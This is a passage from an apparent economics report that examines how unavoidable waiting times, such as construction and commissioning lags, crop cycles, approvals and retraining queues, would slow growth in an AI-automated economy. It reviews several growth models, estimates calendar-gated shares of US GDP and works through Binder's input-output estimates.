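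His main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People may keep some supplementary work, but this does not slow growth. He argues that if computing power keeps growing while some bottleneck still depends only on people, the value of doing more of that work rises until automating it is worth the cost, however high.

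Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, which rules out permanent bottlenecks. He defends this assumption for physical work, which machines can do, and for care, where he thinks enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He doesn't calibrate his model or give dates, so his result describes where an economy ends up and doesn't forecast that bottlenecks will clear quickly.

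### When the model does contain time

Erdil and Besiroglu add an explicit delay to a very simple model economy, in which output is proportional to capital and people invest a fixed share of output. When saving rises, investment catches up gradually, with some of the response coming immediately and some much later. They conclude that delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly.

That depends on how long the delay is and how fast the economy would otherwise grow. The table gives solutions to their equations for several average delays. It also shows the results when the same delay is a fixed wait, so that nothing arrives early. The growth rates are continuously compounded.

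| Average delay | 30% growth becomes, with a gradual response | With a fixed wait | 100% growth becomes, with a gradual response | With a fixed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 24% | 62% | 57% |
| 2 years | 21% | 20% | 50% | 43% |
| 5 years | 16% | 15% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 years | 13% | 10% | 27% | 17% |

A one-year delay slows growth slightly, and a five-year delay cuts 30% growth roughly in half. Longer delays never stop growth in this model, but they narrow the gap between a fast economy and a very fast one. With a fixed ten-year delay, an economy that could otherwise grow at 100% grows at 17%, which is not explosive. These results apply only if the delay affects all investment. Binder's input-output model is more realistic in this respect because it gives equipment and buildings separate lags.

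*GATE* has an "adjustment timescale" for capital that sets how much investment is wasted when capital expands quickly, but it doesn't impose a delay. The default is one year, with a range of six months to two years. If an economy's investment in a year equals the value of its entire capital stock, the model's formula turns about 73% of the spending into new capital at the default setting, 83% at six months and 62% at two years. (Epoch AI's parameter table lists the loss as around 70%, which appears to be the share kept.) At any setting, the new capital works at once, and a planner willing to pay enough can build as fast as they like.

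The value comes from studies of ordinary investment. Groth found one to three years in UK data for 1970 to 2000, and later work with Khan reported values from about 0.1 to 10, depending on the data and the formula. Epoch AI chose a value of one as a rough estimate. The firms in those studies were expanding by a few per cent a year, so the results may be of little use for modelling an economy that is rapidly doubling.

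In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft blog post, Cunningham considers the objection that businesses would take decades to adopt AGI. He adds a much longer lag and finds that it does little to support the objection. Suppose potential output doubles every year, while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, so that half of any gap would remain after 20 years. After five years potential output is 32 times its starting level, and the gap is so large that closing even a small part of it more than doubles actual output. From then on actual output roughly doubles every year.

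Solving this in continuous time gives output of 1.08 times its starting level after two years, 1.6 times after four and 3.8 times after six. In the long run, actual output settles at one twenty-first of potential output, only 4.4 years behind it. Cutting the half-life from 20 years to ten would bring the boom forward by less than a year.

The result follows from assuming that adoption starts immediately and increases with the gain from adopting, which may be reasonable for a business deciding whether to use new software. With a fixed 20-year wait, nothing would happen for 20 years, and output would then stay about a million times below potential. Cunningham intended the calculation as a quick reply to an objection, not a forecast, and he took the 20 years from a deliberately cautious reading of research on how technologies spread.

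He also replies to Jones and Tonetti and to Benjamin Jones, arguing that if AI can do everything a person can, a remaining bottleneck only means that AGI has not arrived. That argument works for tasks left to people, but not for a wait that people could not shorten either.

The opposite assumption is that the economy can absorb only a limited amount of change each year, however large the gain. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) applies this to retraining. Instructors and training places are limited, so when AI displaces workers faster than the system can retrain them, a queue forms, and some people give up and leave the labour force for good.

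He compares two transitions that end with the same amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. The system can retrain at most 2.625% of the workforce a year, which he sets equal to the peak rate of displacement in the slow transition. In the fast transition, displacement peaks at nearly 9% of the workforce a year. The share of displaced workers who leave permanently is 8% in the slow transition and 26% in the fast one.

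Going faster also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so he calculates how large they must be to offset the damage. For the faster transition to break even on market output, AI has to raise labour productivity by 12%, or by 7.2% if time outside work also has value. These are one-off gains at full adoption, not growth rates, and he does not forecast growth.

Reducing capacity does not always increase the loss from moving fast. As he reduces it, the second figure rises from 3.4% to 9.0% and then falls to 7.6%, because with very little capacity many people give up even in the slow transition. The limit is on throughput, and most of the extra waiting is a queue that more instructors would shorten. This waiting is a real drawback of moving fast, but very little of it is irreducible delay.

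### If part of the hard share were really waiting

The models would need different changes to include waiting properly. The effects in the last column come from the models' own results or equations.

| Model | Is there a time delay? | What stands in for waiting | Where the value comes from | What happens when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Yes, for investment | Average delay before investment responds | Assumption | A five-year delay cuts growth from 30% to 16% |
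| *GATE* | No, only a cost of expanding fast | Elasticity of 0.61 between tasks | Survey of capital–labour estimates | With 10% of tasks stuck, the ceiling on labour input runs from 1.6 to 100,000 |
| Jones and Tonetti | No | Share of tasks machines never do (3% or none) | Illustration | Growth either explodes or eventually falls towards 0.5% |
| Benjamin Jones | No | Share of research tasks left to people | Scenarios | Automating 90% of human tasks instead of 25% raises the ceiling from 4 to 225 |
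| Restrepo | No | Computing power needed for each kind of work | Assumed finite | If one bottleneck could never expand, output would stop growing with computing power |
| Cunningham | Yes, for adoption | Half-life of 20 years | Cautious reading of research on adoption | A ten-year half-life brings the boom forward by less than a year |
| Levy Yeyati | Yes, for displaced workers | Retraining capacity of 2.625% of the workforce a year | Peak displacement in the slow transition | The break-even gain rises from 3.4% to 9.0% as capacity tightens, then falls to 7.6% |

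Accounting for calendar time would most clearly change Benjamin Jones's ceilings on how much AI can speed up research. His model raises the ceilings by letting a laboratory spend its savings from AI on the tasks that remain. If those tasks are waits that money cannot shorten, and they must happen one after another, each ceiling falls to its square root. Infinitely capable AI that does 90% of human research tasks would then speed up progress 15-fold instead of 225-fold, and if it did only a quarter of them, progress would double in speed. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do about 85% of human tasks instead of about half. These figures assume that all the remaining work is waiting, which is too pessimistic for most fields, so the ceiling for a field with some long experiments is probably between the original and its square root.

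*GATE*'s default has the same weakness, since it moves workers into stuck tasks, and extra workers don't help when a task is held up by calendar time. Users who think waiting is important could switch this movement off, but only for all tasks at once, which would also stop workers from moving into tasks where they could help.

Even a short delay in the feedback loop would rule out the infinite income that Jones and Tonetti's fast version reaches before 2060, though growth could still become extremely fast. Their slow version would hardly change before 2075, judging by how little the permanently stuck 3% matters over that period. Arguments about waiting are therefore fairly unlikely to change the 2.5% figure much, but arguments about the elasticity or ChatGPT's answers could.

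A delay would not change Restrepo's long-run growth rate as long as the slow work can expand, as it does at the distillery. His result fails only for bottleneck work that cannot expand at all.

Waiting can also limit growth less than human tasks do in these models. Jones and Tonetti's permanently human tasks hold growth down because people improve slowly and their number is limited. If builders can keep adding sites and equipment, a two-year process only delays output. Reclassifying part of the permanently human share as waiting would therefore lower the forecast for the first few years and, in some of these models, raise it afterwards.

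## Sorting GDP by industry according to waiting time

Growth modellers have to assume a share, but it could be estimated more directly by marking the industries in the official list whose output has to wait for biological processes, physical processes or someone's approval, then adding up how much of GDP they produce. The data are free and the calculation takes an afternoon, but nobody seems to have published such a total. In the closest published work, economists argue about which sectors will be slow to benefit from AI, but they sort industries by criteria other than time.

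Any sum of industries' shares of GDP has to use value added. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) defines this as an industry's gross output minus its intermediate inputs, which are what it buys from other industries and uses up. If a farmer who buys nothing sells wheat for $1, and a baker turns it into a $4 loaf, farming's value added is $1 and baking's is $3. Adding up sales would count the wheat twice. Value added across all industries equals GDP, so the shares can be summed.

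### Dourado's four sectors

The economist Eli Dourado argues that a lack of computing is not what holds back housing, energy, transport or health. In housing, he mostly blames land-use policy, and he notes that the internet did not break up the estate agents' cartel, though he once expected it to. Energy and transport projects struggle to get permission. In medicine, he thinks AI could help most by making drugs cheaper to bring to market, but the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, a rise he blames mostly on "industry dysfunction".

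Dourado calls these industries "big ones" but quotes a share only for media, which he does expect AI to transform. He puts media at perhaps 2% of world GDP.

*Value Added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), a table from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, gives a rough size for the other four sectors. In 2023, housing made up 9.5% of US GDP, health care and social assistance 7.4%, transport and warehousing 3.4%, and utilities 1.6%, for a total of about 22%. But three quarters of the housing figure is rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves for houses that already exist. Dourado's complaint is about building new houses, and residential construction was only 1.5% of GDP. Replacing the housing figure with residential construction lowers the total to about 14%.

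Neither figure measures the share of output that has to wait on the calendar. A zoning code that forbids flats on a street blocks them however long a developer waits, and a trial that costs fifty times as much per patient need not take any longer. Some of these obstacles do cause delays, especially permit reviews, but Dourado argues that better AI will not remove them without political change. That could be true whether calendar-gated activity is 1% of the economy or 30%.

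### Cowen's slow half

The economist Tyler Cowen sorts sectors by how easily their institutions shut down. In Advisor Perspectives' *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven* (2024), he observed that a nonprofit can do its job badly for years before donors notice, and may keep receiving bequests even after they do. Firms in competitive industries have to adopt AI or lose their customers, but much of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector doesn't face that pressure.

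In the 2024 column, Cowen called these sectors' share of the economy "debatable". A few months later, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) described them as "a big chunk" of GDP. By January 2026 his estimate was roughly half, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a brief summary of his views that lists government, nonprofits, higher education and large parts of health care.

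Cowen's figure of half is hard to reproduce from value added. Government produced 11.3% of GDP in mid-2024, according to the Economic Report of the President. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts private education, health care and social assistance together at 8.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Religious, grant-making, civic and similar organisations add another 0.8%. The total is about 21%, which already includes every private clinic and dentist, as well as the hospitals and universities that make up much of the nonprofit sector. Cowen may have had spending in mind, which would give a larger share because hospital bills include drugs and equipment made by other industries, and governments pass on a lot of money without producing output from it themselves. His figure is probably best read as a loose way of saying that the share is large.

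A bigger problem here is that slow adoption differs from slow production. Farms and building firms often go bankrupt, so Cowen's test puts them with the fast sectors, though wheat grows and concrete cures as slowly as ever. The test puts a benefits office that could approve a form in a second, but takes six weeks because nobody makes it change, with the slow sectors. Health care is the only large sector that would count as slow in both adoption and production.

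Cowen also expects the slow part to grow, because of the Baumol effect. Ramani and Wang's essay in The Gradient cites work by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok that uses the same effect to explain why health care and education have become so expensive. But these services took a larger share of income because they need a lot of labour, and the explanation doesn't require operations or lessons to take longer than they used to.

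One of Cowen's examples does involve waiting. He argues that if AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times faster, the constraint becomes the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. But the limit he describes is on the number of drugs approved per year. With enough extra reviewers, the agency could approve ten times as many even if each review took as long as it does now.

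He forecasts that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, but calls this "very much a guess". He does not derive the forecast from the size of the slow sectors, so correcting their share of GDP from a half to a fifth would not show how to correct the forecast.

### Work that people can't do from a laptop

Forecasters can also estimate the share of work that requires somebody to be physically present, but such work is not necessarily slow. Jones and Tonetti put work that people could do remotely at roughly a third of GDP, which leaves two thirds for everything else.

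Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), discussing a paper by Jones, links a 19% rise in GDP to AI's effect on all cognitive labour. The 19% is a gain in output, and cognitive labour's share of the economy could be much larger. For example, the CES formula gives a 19% gain if a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive and the elasticity is 0.3. Because the 19% is not a share, subtracting it from 100% does not measure how much of the economy is slow.

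Plenty of physical work involves no significant minimum wait. Packing boxes in a warehouse and making cheese sandwiches are limited by the speed of human hands, so a good enough robot could do either job many times faster. But some people with desk jobs spend much of a project waiting. A statistician can't report two-year survival until two years have passed, and a planning lawyer has to wait out a 30-day comment period.

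The remote-work share is useful for asking what AI could do before robots become good, but it has very little to do with how long things take. Some waiting involves no work at all, such as whisky's years in the barrel, so a survey of jobs would miss it, as would Jones and Tonetti's task lists. Better robots would also shrink the part of the economy that needs human hands, perhaps quickly, but wheat would still take a season to grow.

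### An illustrative count

The count below illustrates the method, using the latest figures available for each industry. It classifies whole industries as slow, regardless of how much of their work actually involves waiting.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts US GDP in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $32.6 trillion. The narrow count includes only farming, forestry, fishing and hunting, whose pace depends on plants and animals. By the Bureau's figures, these industries produced $246 billion, or 0.8% of GDP.

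The middle count adds construction, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) puts at $1.37 trillion, or 4.2% of GDP, and the manufacture of medicines, at 0.9%. The broad count adds sectors in which producers need a lot of permission. Health care and social assistance add about 7.6%, which is the 8.7% above minus the 1.1% that the BEA attributes to private education. Utilities add 1.6% ($532 billion, according to the BEA), transport and warehousing 3.3%, and mining 1.4%.

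The last two columns apply the CES ceiling to each total, on the harsh assumption that output in the marked industries can never grow.

| Count | Industries added | Share they add | Total | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Farming, forestry, fishing, hunting | 0.8% | 0.8% | 5.1 | 130 |
| Middle | Construction, medicines | 5.1% | 5.9% | 2.6 | 17 |
| Broad | Health care and social assistance, utilities, transport and warehousing, mining | 13.9% | 19.8% | 1.7 | 5 |

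The total rises 26-fold from the narrow count to the broad one. Ten years of growth at 30% would require a ceiling of at least 13.8. At an elasticity of 0.5, the middle count allows a decade of such growth, but the broad count rules it out. Both counts use the same government tables, and they differ mainly in whether they treat services such as hospital care as limited by waiting time in the way that growing crops is.

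The list of industries also has no obvious cutoff. Banks, insurers and lawyers need licences too, and adding finance, insurance and legal services brings the total to about 28%. Adding government and housing would bring it to 49%. That is close to Cowen's figure of half, but only because the count would then include nearly every industry that anyone has described as slow.

Errors in the data are small by comparison. The figures for medicines are from 2023, those for transport and mining from mid-2024, and the private education share from the third quarter of 2025, but most of these shares change by only a few tenths of a point from year to year. The BEA leaves its most detailed estimates out of its published tables because their quality is "significantly less" than that of the larger totals. This affects the figure for medicines, but an error of a third in that figure would change the broad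 total by only 0.3 points.

Even the narrow count, which looks the most reliable, changes for reasons unrelated to waiting time. Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting made up 1.1% of GDP at the end of 2022. By the second quarter of 2026 their share had fallen by a third, although the growing season had not shortened by a third. The share depends on crop prices, fertiliser costs and how fast the rest of the economy grows.

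The narrow count also excludes whisky, this report's standard example of a slow product. Whisky is part of beverage manufacturing, which was 0.2% of GDP in 2023 and mostly makes drinks that don't need long aging. Cement and concrete products are part of another manufacturing line, at 0.3%. An analyst could add both lines, but they would also bring in a lot of output that involves little waiting, such as lemonade and window glass.

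### Slow industries are mostly not waiting

The lemonade problem affects every industry in the count. Construction was 4.4% of GDP in 2023, of which maintenance and repair accounted for 0.7 percentage points. Much of that is work like fixing a roof, where the time needed depends on how fast the roofer works. On a new building, the concrete has to harden, but people also dig, lift, wire, plaster and paint, and robots could speed up all of those tasks.

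Suppose, for illustration, that all of the value added in the narrow count is gated, but only a tenth of the value added in the other industries in the broad count is. The broad total then falls from 19.8% to 2.7%. If half of the value added in those other industries is gated, the total is about 10%. Nobody has measured this fraction across industries, and the guess affects the total about as much as the choice of industries does.

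For medicines, the sum counts the wrong products. A drug company earns nearly all its revenue from drugs that regulators approved years ago, and a factory can make those pills as fast as its machines run. Drugs still going through trials have no sales, so they contribute nothing directly to the 0.9%.

Electricity raises a similar difficulty. A power station produces it the instant someone uses it, but building another station and connecting it to the grid takes time. Utilities face this delay only when they expand, while every wheat crop takes a season, however many farms there are. The delay would hardly matter in a steady economy but could matter a great deal in one that doubles every year. Today's value added in utilities doesn't capture it, because that figure measures the output of plants finished long ago.

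Some services are sold by the day or month, such as nursing home care, hotel stays and rented housing. More intelligence can't shorten a week in a nursing home, so the definition of calendar-gated activity, read literally, might cover these services. Nursing and residential care, accommodation and housing together made up 11% of GDP in 2023. But a nursing home resident has a bed from the first night, and other residents can stay in other rooms at the same time. It would be odd to count these services in a measure of what might hold back growth, but excluding them requires a rule.

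### Where research disappears

Research probably contains some of the most important waiting in the economy, and industry shares barely register it. Pharmaceutical companies invested $150 billion in research and development in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). That is about 0.5% of GDP. (It would be a mistake to add this to the 0.9% for medicines, because the value added of drug makers already includes some of it.)

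The 0.5% measures how much research costs, not how long it takes. If companies finished every trial in half the time on the same budget, the share would still be 0.5%, although patients would get new drugs years earlier. During a long follow-up, a nurse might telephone each patient twice a year. Those calls add almost nothing to GDP, even if the timing of the drug's release depends on them. A short laboratory project with a large staff would add far more.

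Delay mainly holds back output that does not exist yet. GDP in 2026 does not include medicines that people would be taking by now if the trials had been shorter. An industry count could therefore correctly show that drug research is a trivial share of current output, even if slow research kept a treatment that millions of people want off the market for years.

### A dollar of flowers and a dollar of electricity

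Summing value added also gives every dollar the same weight, regardless of how much other output depends on it. In the bread example, only the farmer's $1, a quarter of the loaf's value, comes from the industry that waits on the season. The baker's $3 counts as ungated output, but if the harvest fails and the baker has no other grain, the whole loaf is lost.

Electric power generation, transmission and distribution made up 1.3% of US GDP in 2023. Almost every other industry needs electricity, so a long delay in expanding the supply could hold up much more than 1.3% of the economy. An equally long delay in expanding cut-flower production would affect little beyond the supply of flowers. Under Hulten's theorem, industries could be ranked by size alone, but the theorem holds only for small changes.

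The missing information is who buys from whom, and which of those purchases a growing economy cannot postpone. A longer list of slow industries would not supply it.

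## Input-output estimates of how much delays slow an automated economy

Input-output tables list how much of each industry's product every other industry uses in a year. In the US tables, one entry gives the dollars of aluminium that go into aircraft, and another gives the dollars of electricity that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

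Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to work out how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, and how much slower it would grow if new factories and equipment took time to arrive. Unlike a count of industries, the resulting measure of growth lost to delay includes how a delay in one industry holds back the others that buy from it.

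### From fifteen machines to 398 industries

A hypothetical economy has two industries. A factory with ten machines uses ten tonnes of steel a year to make ten new machines, and a mill with five machines makes that steel. The 15 machines therefore produce ten more each year. If robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything, all ten can go into new factories and mills, and the growth rate is 10/15, or 0.67 a year. If one of the 15 machines wears out each year, the net gain is nine, and the rate falls to 0.6.

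The growth rate also depends on how machines are divided between the works and the mills. With five machines in the works and ten in mills, the economy would make only five new machines a year, along with 15 tonnes of steel it couldn't use. It would at first grow half as fast, and a sensible planner would put every new machine into the works until the balance was right. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the growth rate at the best mix, where no industry makes too much or too little for the others.

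Binder does the same accounting by computer for the real economy, using 398 industries. The computer searches for the growth rate and the mix at which each industry's output exactly covers what other industries use up, what wears out, and what they need to expand. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one such mix exists.

The purchases come from the 2017 tables, the latest at this level of detail. Binder takes data on each industry's buildings and equipment from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's fixed-asset records, in which equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures lose 2% to 4%. Private firms also depend on public roads, water systems and power plants, so Binder adds about $7 trillion of those to the $27 trillion that firms own.

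The economy must also build the machines that replace workers. In the central case, a $30,000 robot body running around the clock does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and $425,000 of data centre does the cognitive work of about 130. Even if this labour were free, the economy would grow only slightly faster, because most of its effort goes into ordinary buildings and machinery.

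How hard the plants run matters more. The continuously compounded growth rate is 0.56 a year if they run as they do now, 0.79 if they run as they would in a wartime emergency, with some time off for maintenance, and 1.26 if they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two. A rate of 0.79 means doubling every ten and a half months, while the 30% annual growth that counts as explosive is a rate of 0.26.

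Coarser data for other rich countries give similar answers. With free labour and present-day running hours, Germany's rate is 0.39 and France's is 0.68, with most others in between. (Binder sets aside higher figures for Ireland and the UK because the data behind them look unreliable.)

No industry in this calculation can swap one input for another, so the elasticity of substitution within each recipe is zero. In the CES arithmetic, an elasticity that low would stop growth if any essential input stayed fixed. But this economy can make more of everything it uses, including its workers, so a delay lowers the growth rate without putting a ceiling on output.

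### What a delay does to the growth rate

Suppose all new capital starts work τ years after the economy commits materials to it. The capital that starts work today came out of the output of τ years ago. If the economy grows at rate g, output was then smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−gτ). So if the growth rate would be a without the delay, with the delay it is

g = a·exp(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a delay slows the economy more when growth is faster. Repeated substitution solves it. With a = 0.79 and a six-month delay, substituting 0.79 for the growth rate on the right-hand side gives 0.53, substituting 0.53 gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at 0.59. With a two-year delay, the answer is 0.37.

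The next table shows the equation's solutions for more productive economies. "Twice as productive" means that the same buildings and machines produce twice as much new capital each year.

| Productivity of capital | No delay | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's emergency rate | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Twice as productive | 1.58 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Ten times as productive | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

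Making capital ten times as productive raises growth tenfold with no delay, but less than threefold with a two-year delay. This is because better technology raises a factory's output once it opens but doesn't shorten the wait before it opens. Starting from a growth rate g, a 1% gain in productivity raises the growth rate by about 1/(1 + gτ) per cent, where τ is the delay. In the top row, that is 0.77% with a six-month delay and 0.57% with a two-year delay.

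When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, g is roughly ln(aτ)/τ. Growth then depends on the logarithm of productivity, so with a two-year delay each further tenfold improvement in productivity adds less than 1.15 to the growth rate. Shortening the delay becomes more effective than raising productivity. At today's productivity and a two-year delay, doubling productivity still helps more, raising growth from 0.37 to 0.54, while halving the delay raises it to 0.49. In the bottom row, doubling productivity again would raise growth from 1.0 to about 1.3, while halving the delay would raise it to 1.6.

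### Delays in the full model

The first part of Binder's series uses one construction lag for structures and another for equipment, which includes everything else. The table shows the maximum self-reproduction rate for plants running at the emergency level.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
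| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A two-year lag on structures alone leaves growth at 0.49, compared with 0.37 if all capital has the same lag, because structures are only about half of capital by value and the rest can be used immediately. Unlike the simple equation, the full model can also limit the slowdown by shifting towards industries that need fewer buildings.

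These lags are shorter than construction times. A factory's foundations sit idle for the whole build, but the last machines arrive just before it opens, so the average dollar is tied up for about half the construction period. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which makes the lag a little under three months. Most factories take one to two years, for a lag of six months to a year. The six-month column corresponds to a fairly ordinary factory that takes a year to build, and Binder thinks robot crews could cut that to three to six months.

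Binder summarises the effect of delays by combining a six-month lag for structures with a one-month lag for equipment, after allowing for costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels.

| How hard plants run | Growth without lags | With lags | Growth lost | With lags, after people consume some output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.51 | 0.45 | 12% | 0.23 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.64 | 0.55 | 14% | 0.30 |
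| Emergency | 0.70 | 0.59 | 16% | 0.32 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.20 | 0.95 | 21% | 0.57 |

The loss from delays rises with the speed of the economy, as the equation implies. Consumption, shown in the last column, causes a larger loss, removing about half of the growth in most rows. Binder calculates this loss from a standard model of how people trade off spending now against spending later. Other assumptions also matter more than delays. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the central case, growth at the emergency level falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before any lags. Powering everything from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, lowers it to 0.45.

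By the simple equation, an average delay of about 3.7 years on all capital would lower an economy's growth rate from 0.70 to 0.26, the threshold for explosive growth. Because the average dollar is tied up for half the build time, both structures and equipment would have to take more than seven years to build. If people consumed half of the output available for expansion, an average delay of 1.1 years would be enough. Delays of the usual length are therefore unlikely to prevent explosive growth in a fully automated economy that reinvests nearly everything, but they could easily do so in one that doesn't. This comparison is loose because the threshold refers to GDP, while Binder's rates refer to physical output.

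### The first doubling takes longer

These are all steady rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from it. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output now and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of the series looks for the quickest route from today's mix to that one, using a simplified version of the tables with 71 industries and keeping consumption at or above its present level. The binding constraint is mostly electricity and other utilities, which every industry needs and which are slow to expand.

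Delays slow the economy more on the way to steady growth than once it gets there. If the economy reinvests at most half of its output, utilities output first doubles in 2.6 years with no delay, 4.3 years with a half-year delay on all new capital, and 5.8 years with a one-year delay. The half-year delay therefore adds about 20 months to the first doubling. By the simple equation, it would add less than four months to each doubling in a steady economy growing at 0.79 per year.

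The likely reason is that the early investments depend on one another. The economy has to build factories for machine tools, then use the tools to equip other factories, and only then build many more power plants, with a delay at each stage. In steady growth, all these stages happen at once. After the first doubling, the mix is close to the best one, and the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years with the half-year delay.

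Even these figures assume the technology is already mature. Binder's planner has capable robots from the first day, knows how to build automated factories, and begins redirecting investment immediately. Real investors would probably hesitate, and the first automated building sites would be slower than later ones. But the economy may have already shifted a long way towards robots and data centres before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

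### A separate lag for each industry

Two lags for the whole economy are crude, so the third part of the series replaces them with more specific ones. Every purchase by every industry could have its own delay, but that would require more than 300,000 numbers. Binder reduces these to about 1,600 by treating each delay as the sum of a delay for the product, such as the time it takes to put up a type of building, and a delay for the buyer, such as the time a smelter needs before it runs properly.

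This estimate separates several kinds of waiting that a single construction lag combines. Nineteen industries, including metals, refining, cement, chip-making and electric power, have a commissioning period after construction ends. Production also takes time: a few hours to a day at a refinery, three days for steel, a week for aluminium, and 90 days for a wafer of advanced chips. Goods then take time to reach the buyer.

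Binder's fast scenario, which leaves out all regulatory time, cuts each of these to the shortest time anyone has demonstrated. Some physical minimums remain. Concrete and the heat-resistant linings of furnaces still have to cure, new catalysts need conditioning, and a new chip factory needs time to raise the proportion of its chips that work. Drugs grown in living cells still need 30 to 60 days of cell culture. The 90-day chip cycle, however, seems to fall to about a month, because Binder makes production three times faster everywhere outside farming and forestry.

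With all these lags included, growth at the emergency level falls from 0.79 to 0.68, a loss of 14%.

The same part of the series gives 0.63 as the growth rate under the earlier two-lag method for a six-month structure lag and a 1.2-month equipment lag. But 1.2 months is 0.10 years, and Binder's table has 0.66 for that combination. The 0.63 is one row further down, where the equipment lag is three months, so the most likely explanation is that someone read the wrong row. An out-of-date figure should be higher than 0.66, because Binder's revision of the table on 9 May 2026 lowered the growth rates. The later method, unlike the earlier one, also delays the replacement of worn-out capital, but a rough calculation with half the capital in structures suggests that this would lower the rate by only about 0.01. The gap between 0.63 and 0.66 changes the doubling time by less than three weeks.

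### Faster methods, and a test with trees

The third part also estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it stopped using methods designed around human workers. Robots don't need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. Removing these raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 with the fast-scenario lags still in place. The fourth part of the series gives 1.15 for what appears to be the same economy without lags. If it is the same economy, removing the human facilities increases the share of growth lost to delay from 14% to 23%, because a given delay reduces growth by a larger share when the economy is growing faster.

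Binder then tries better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and more labour in place of machinery, which together bring growth to 1.28. Another version lets the economy choose among production recipes from five sets of US tables, going back to 1947. Older factories used more workers and less capital, which is an advantage when robot labour is cheap. The best results are 1.69 to 1.84, and Binder's central estimate with all these changes is between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

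Forestry is the closest the series comes to a test of calendar-gated activity. Binder normally allows it 90 days, enough to harvest and mill standing trees. Assuming a one-year growing cycle instead changes the results that use historical recipes by 0.15 to 0.45 a year. That is a large change for an industry that is only part of the 0.8% of US GDP from farming, forestry, fishing and hunting. It supports the suspicion that an industry's share of GDP is a poor guide to how much its delays matter.

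One year is also a very short time to grow timber. Suppose instead that timber takes 25 years to grow, makes up a thousandth of the economy's costs, and incurs its whole cost at planting. This year's planting has to supply the economy 25 years from now, which will be exp(25g) times as large. Planting would take up all of today's output once exp(25g) reached 1,000, so g could be no higher than 0.28 a year, or about 32% annual growth. With a one-year wait, the same calculation gives a limit of 6.9, which is too high to ever constrain growth.

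A real economy would cut down existing forests first and meanwhile learn to build without wood. The fixed recipes rule that out, so they overstate how much a slow input would limit growth if it has a substitute. But a slow input with no substitute, even a tiny one, could hold growth to a small fraction of Binder's rates if the wait were decades long. It therefore matters whether any such input exists among capital goods, and Binder's list of lags doesn't contain one.

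The fourth part of the series instead designs an energy system purely for rapid growth, with thin solar panels that last a year. A version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, which allows a growth rate of up to 35 a year. The materials spend an average of 2.4 days in processing, which alone lowers the limit to 29. Including the factories and the time needed to build them lowers it to 16 a year, or a doubling every 16 days. This limit applies only to the energy supply. Binder thinks complicated products such as robots and chips might slow growth further, and finds them harder to analyse from physical principles.

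### Robots and chips

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar consider robots that build robot factories and also estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. They call their work "a rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The agreement with Binder is mildly reassuring because they reached a similar estimate without dividing the economy into 398 industries. But both estimates assume that machines can do all the work, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason.

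Robot production is growing much more slowly today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time across all types of robot at about three years, and finds that output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers (the gears in a robot's joints) currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, around 30 times present output, so a boom could begin before reducers ran short. The delay for new factories fits Binder's slow first doubling better than a steady doubling every year.

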